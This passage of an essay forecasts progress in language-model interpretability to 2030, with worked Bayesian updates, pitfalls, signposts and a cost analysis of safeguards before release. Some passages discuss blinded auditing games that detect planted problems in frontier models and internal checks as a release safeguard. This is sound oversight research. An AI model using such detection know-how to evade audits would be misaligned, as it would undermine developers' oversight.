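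Interpretability researchers have full access to a network and can repeat an experiment as often as they like, so research on the worm is too pessimistic a guide to how long their work will take. But developers have had a complete wiring diagram of their language models from the start, and, as with the worm, the diagram wasn't enough to explain them.

Better maps sometimes lead to mechanisms. In fruit flies, biologists knew of two subtypes of a visual neuron called Dm3, and mapping the wiring revealed a third. From the wiring alone, they predicted a circuit for recognising shapes, and recordings in living flies later confirmed the predicted function. Complete labels for a language model could help in the same way, but they would probably take time to improve trace share or detection share.

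### Turning base rates into a forecast

A forecaster can combine base rates with new evidence as follows:

1. Fix the measure, the network and the scoring rule.
2. Give each growth model a prior weight, which is its probability before the new evidence.
3. Estimate how likely the new observation was under each model.
4. Multiply each weight by that likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent.
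5. Estimate separately how much the total to be explained will grow.
6. Report the chance of each range of outcomes as well as the average.

Suppose a forecaster gives linear growth a weight of 35 percent, diminishing returns 45 percent and a step change 20 percent. These weights and the other inputs to this example are invented. The step-change model gives a 33 percent chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2030, so the overall chance is 20 percent of 33 percent, or about 7 percent. That is slightly above the 5.5 percent from the rate per reading in AI Impacts' data and well above the 2.3 percent for a single conjecture.

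Researchers then report that a new method makes a small network much easier to interpret, though nobody has tried it on the network in the forecast. The forecaster thinks such a report is twice as likely if the field needs only one more tool for a breakthrough.

| | Linear | Diminishing returns | Step change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Chance of the report under this model | 20% | 20% | 40% |
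| Weight times chance | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| New weight | 29% | 38% | 33% |

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so likelihoods of 5, 5 and 10 percent would give the same new weights. An observation that is equally likely under every model leaves the weights unchanged.

The new weights give the following chances for coverage of the fixed network at the end of 2030, using the outcomes from the earlier examples:

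| Coverage in 2030 | Chance before the report | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (step change, no breakthrough) | 13% | 22% |
| 32% (diminishing returns) | 45% | 38% |
| 50% (linear) | 35% | 29% |
| 58% (step change, with breakthrough) | 7% | 11% |
| **Average coverage** | **38%** | **37%** |

The average hardly moves, although the chance of the best outcome rises by more than half. The chance of the worst outcome rises even more in percentage points. The encouraging report has this effect because it supports a model in which little happens without a breakthrough, and the chance of a breakthrough by 2030 is still only one in three.

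### What drives the result

The main judgement is how much more likely the report was under a step change than under the other two models. Varying that ratio shows how much depends on it:

| How likely the report was under a step change, relative to the others | Weight on step change | Chance of 18% coverage | Chance of 58% coverage | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 11% | 7% | 4% | 39% |
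| Equally likely | 20% | 13% | 7% | 38% |
| 2 times as likely | 33% | 22% | 11% | 37% |
| 5 times as likely | 56% | 37% | 18% | 35% |
| 10 times as likely | 71% | 48% | 24% | 34% |

Even complete certainty that the step-change model is right would raise the chance of 58 percent coverage to only 33 percent. Raising it further would take evidence about the hazard rate. With the ratio left at 2, doubling the hazard rate to 0.2 would raise the chance of the best outcome as much as raising the ratio to 5. A forecaster excited by a result should therefore ask whether it shows that a breakthrough is possible or that one is close.

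As a practical example of a ratio near 2, the early-warning test for surges in AI research topics described by Khanbayov and Kurban has a ratio of about 2.4. Although the test uses four criteria with thresholds fixed on earlier data, nearly three out of four of its warnings are false. A single promising paper may well deserve a lower ratio.

### Adding growth in the network

So far, the forecast concerns one fixed network. For the leading network of 2030, the forecaster also has to estimate how much the number of mechanisms will grow, if at all. Suppose the number has a 40 percent chance of staying the same, a 40 percent chance of doubling and a 20 percent chance of growing tenfold.

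| Coverage at the end of 2030 | Fixed network | Leading network |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 0% | 29% |
| 10 to 20% | 22% | 24% |
| 20 to 40% | 38% | 31% |
| Above 40% | 40% | 16% |
| **Average coverage** | **37%** | **23%** |

The average falls by 14 points, compared with one point for the report about the new method. Coverage also has a 29 percent chance of ending up below its 2026 level of 10 percent. In this example, spending an hour estimating the growth of the total would improve the forecast more than spending it arguing about breakthroughs.

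The calculation assumes that growth in the total is independent of progress in interpretability. This is probably wrong, because more capable AI could both make networks more complicated and help explain them. If so, the forecaster should use different growth models for each size of network. A real forecast should also put a range around each curve rather than assume exactly 18 or 32 percent.

### Four ways to get the update wrong

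The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the forecaster treated an essay and a news story about it as two independent reports, each with a ratio of 2, the weight on a step change would rise to 50 percent instead of 33. Five reports counted this way would raise it to 89 percent. The ratio for a second report should compare how likely that report was under each scenario, given the first. A follow-up by the same team with the same tools might have a 90 percent chance of success under a step change and 75 percent otherwise, a ratio of only 1.2. Base rates belong in the prior weights, so they shouldn't count again as new evidence.

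Publicity also barely helps to distinguish the scenarios, because surprising claims attract attention whether or not they hold up. In Zvi's collection of reactions to the October 2026 neuron audit, one OpenAI employee suggested that people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history", though Zvi thought the excitement was excessive.

A change in how coverage is measured can create an apparent jump when there was no real one. With a weight of 20 percent on a step change, the chance of a real jump in the next year is about 1.9 percent. Suppose a looser standard or a lenient judge creates an apparent jump in 5 percent of years without a real one. An apparent jump then has only a 28 percent chance of being real. Repeating the old test could reduce the rate of false jumps to, say, 0.5 percent, which would raise that chance to about 80 percent. One inexpensive replication can therefore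 be worth more than several new papers with impressive numbers.

Even when the measure stays the same, whether a result counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which put the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead. Forecasters should write down the trend they expect before they see the next reading.

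The scenarios also overlap, partly because jumps tend to come with a new rate of progress. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

The earlier step-change model leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough speeds up later progress. If a breakthrough came at the end of 2028 and ordinary progress then rose from 2 to 10 points a year, coverage would reach 74 percent in 2030 instead of 58. A forecaster can add this as another model and reserve perhaps 10 percent probability for unlisted possibilities. Estimating the probability of each range of coverage directly also helps, because the ranges don't overlap the way scenarios can.

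### Signposts to 2030

The most useful signposts are results that would be likely under one scenario and unlikely under another.

| When | What to look for | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | An outside team repeats the audit of GPT-2 XL's neurons with the 2023 test, and adds random combinations of neurons as a control | A step change in labels if many more neurons pass and the random combinations fail; a changed measure if the old score barely rises |
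| End of 2027 | Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems, on a strict reading | Steady gains or a step change if Anthropic meets it; very little if it doesn't |
| Yearly, 2027 to 2030 | Blinded auditing games on frontier models, with and without internal tools | Steady gains if the tools' advantage keeps growing; diminishing returns if it levels off; a step change if it leaps; outpacing if it shrinks with each new model |
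| Yearly, 2027 to 2030 | Coverage of one fixed network on an unchanged test | Steady gains if the yearly increases are equal; diminishing returns if they shrink; a step change if coverage is nearly flat apart from one jump |
| Each major release to 2030 | The same test on each new leading network | Outpacing if coverage falls from one network to the next while it rises on the fixed one |
| By the end of 2030 | Researchers use a circuit to predict a surprising failure in a capable model, then observe it | A step change in tracing if this suddenly becomes routine |

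We would learn little if the 2027 goal were missed, because most forecasters already expect that. Suppose the chance of meeting it is 10 percent under linear growth, 5 percent under diminishing returns and 15 percent under a step change. With the original weights, missing the goal would raise the probability of diminishing returns only from 45 to 47 percent, while meeting it would lower that probability to 26 percent.

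In a blinded auditing game, the investigators don't know whether a model has a planted problem, and the judges don't know which investigators had internal tools. Some of the models should have no planted problem, because otherwise a tool that reports a fault in every model would look excellent. The models also need to be close to the frontier, since success on an older open model is weak evidence about a system with more mechanisms and less readable reasoning.

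Measuring coverage repeatedly on one fixed network would quickly test the simplest step-change model. For the end of 2027, that model predicts 12 percent coverage without a breakthrough and 52 percent with one. A measurement of 19 percent from 500 sampled neurons would be nearly five standard errors above the lower figure and would almost rule out this simple model, though a breakthrough could still come on top of faster ordinary progress.

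Steady gains and diminishing returns take much longer to tell apart. In the earlier diminishing-returns example, sampling error would still hide the bend at the end of 2029 with a sample of 500 neurons a year, but the bend would show by then with 10,000. Auditors should choose a large sample now and keep part of it secret so that nobody can tune a method to that part.

### Acting on a split forecast

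Suppose a developer plans to release a system at the end of 2030 and could use an internal check that works once researchers have explained at least 20 percent of the system. In the example above, the check has about a 47 percent chance of working, even though average coverage of the leading network is 23 percent. A developer who looked only at the average would expect the check to work.

The developer also has other safeguards, such as behavioural tests and limits on what the system can do. Releasing the system with no protection would cause an expected harm of 100 units. The other safeguards cost 30 units and reduce the expected harm to 25. The check costs 10 units and, if it works, removes 80 percent of the remaining harm.

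| Plan (illustration) | Expected spending | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal check only | 10 | 62 | 72 |
| Other safeguards only | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Both from the start | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Other safeguards now, with a decision on the check in 2029 | 36 | 16 | 51 |

In the last plan, the developer spends 2 units now to keep the check possible, and the other 8 only if coverage in 2029 shows that the check will work. This is the cheapest plan because the developer can wait for the 2029 result before deciding whether to spend the 8 units. It depends on someone running the same test every year, and on that result being a reliable guide to 2030.

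Adding the internal check from the start prevents 20 units of harm if it works and costs 10, so it is worth building immediately if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If every harm were three times as large, that threshold would fall to 17 percent. A developer of a very dangerous system should therefore invest in both kinds of protection even when the internal check will probably fail, unless it can safely wait for the 2029 reading.

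A developer should also decide in advance what it will do if researchers have explained too little of its system. For example, it could commit to a limited release if they have explained less than 20 percent by June 2030. By then it will have spent heavily on the launch and will have a strong incentive to choose a more generous measure, so it should specify the test, the threshold and an outside group to run the test when it makes the commitment.
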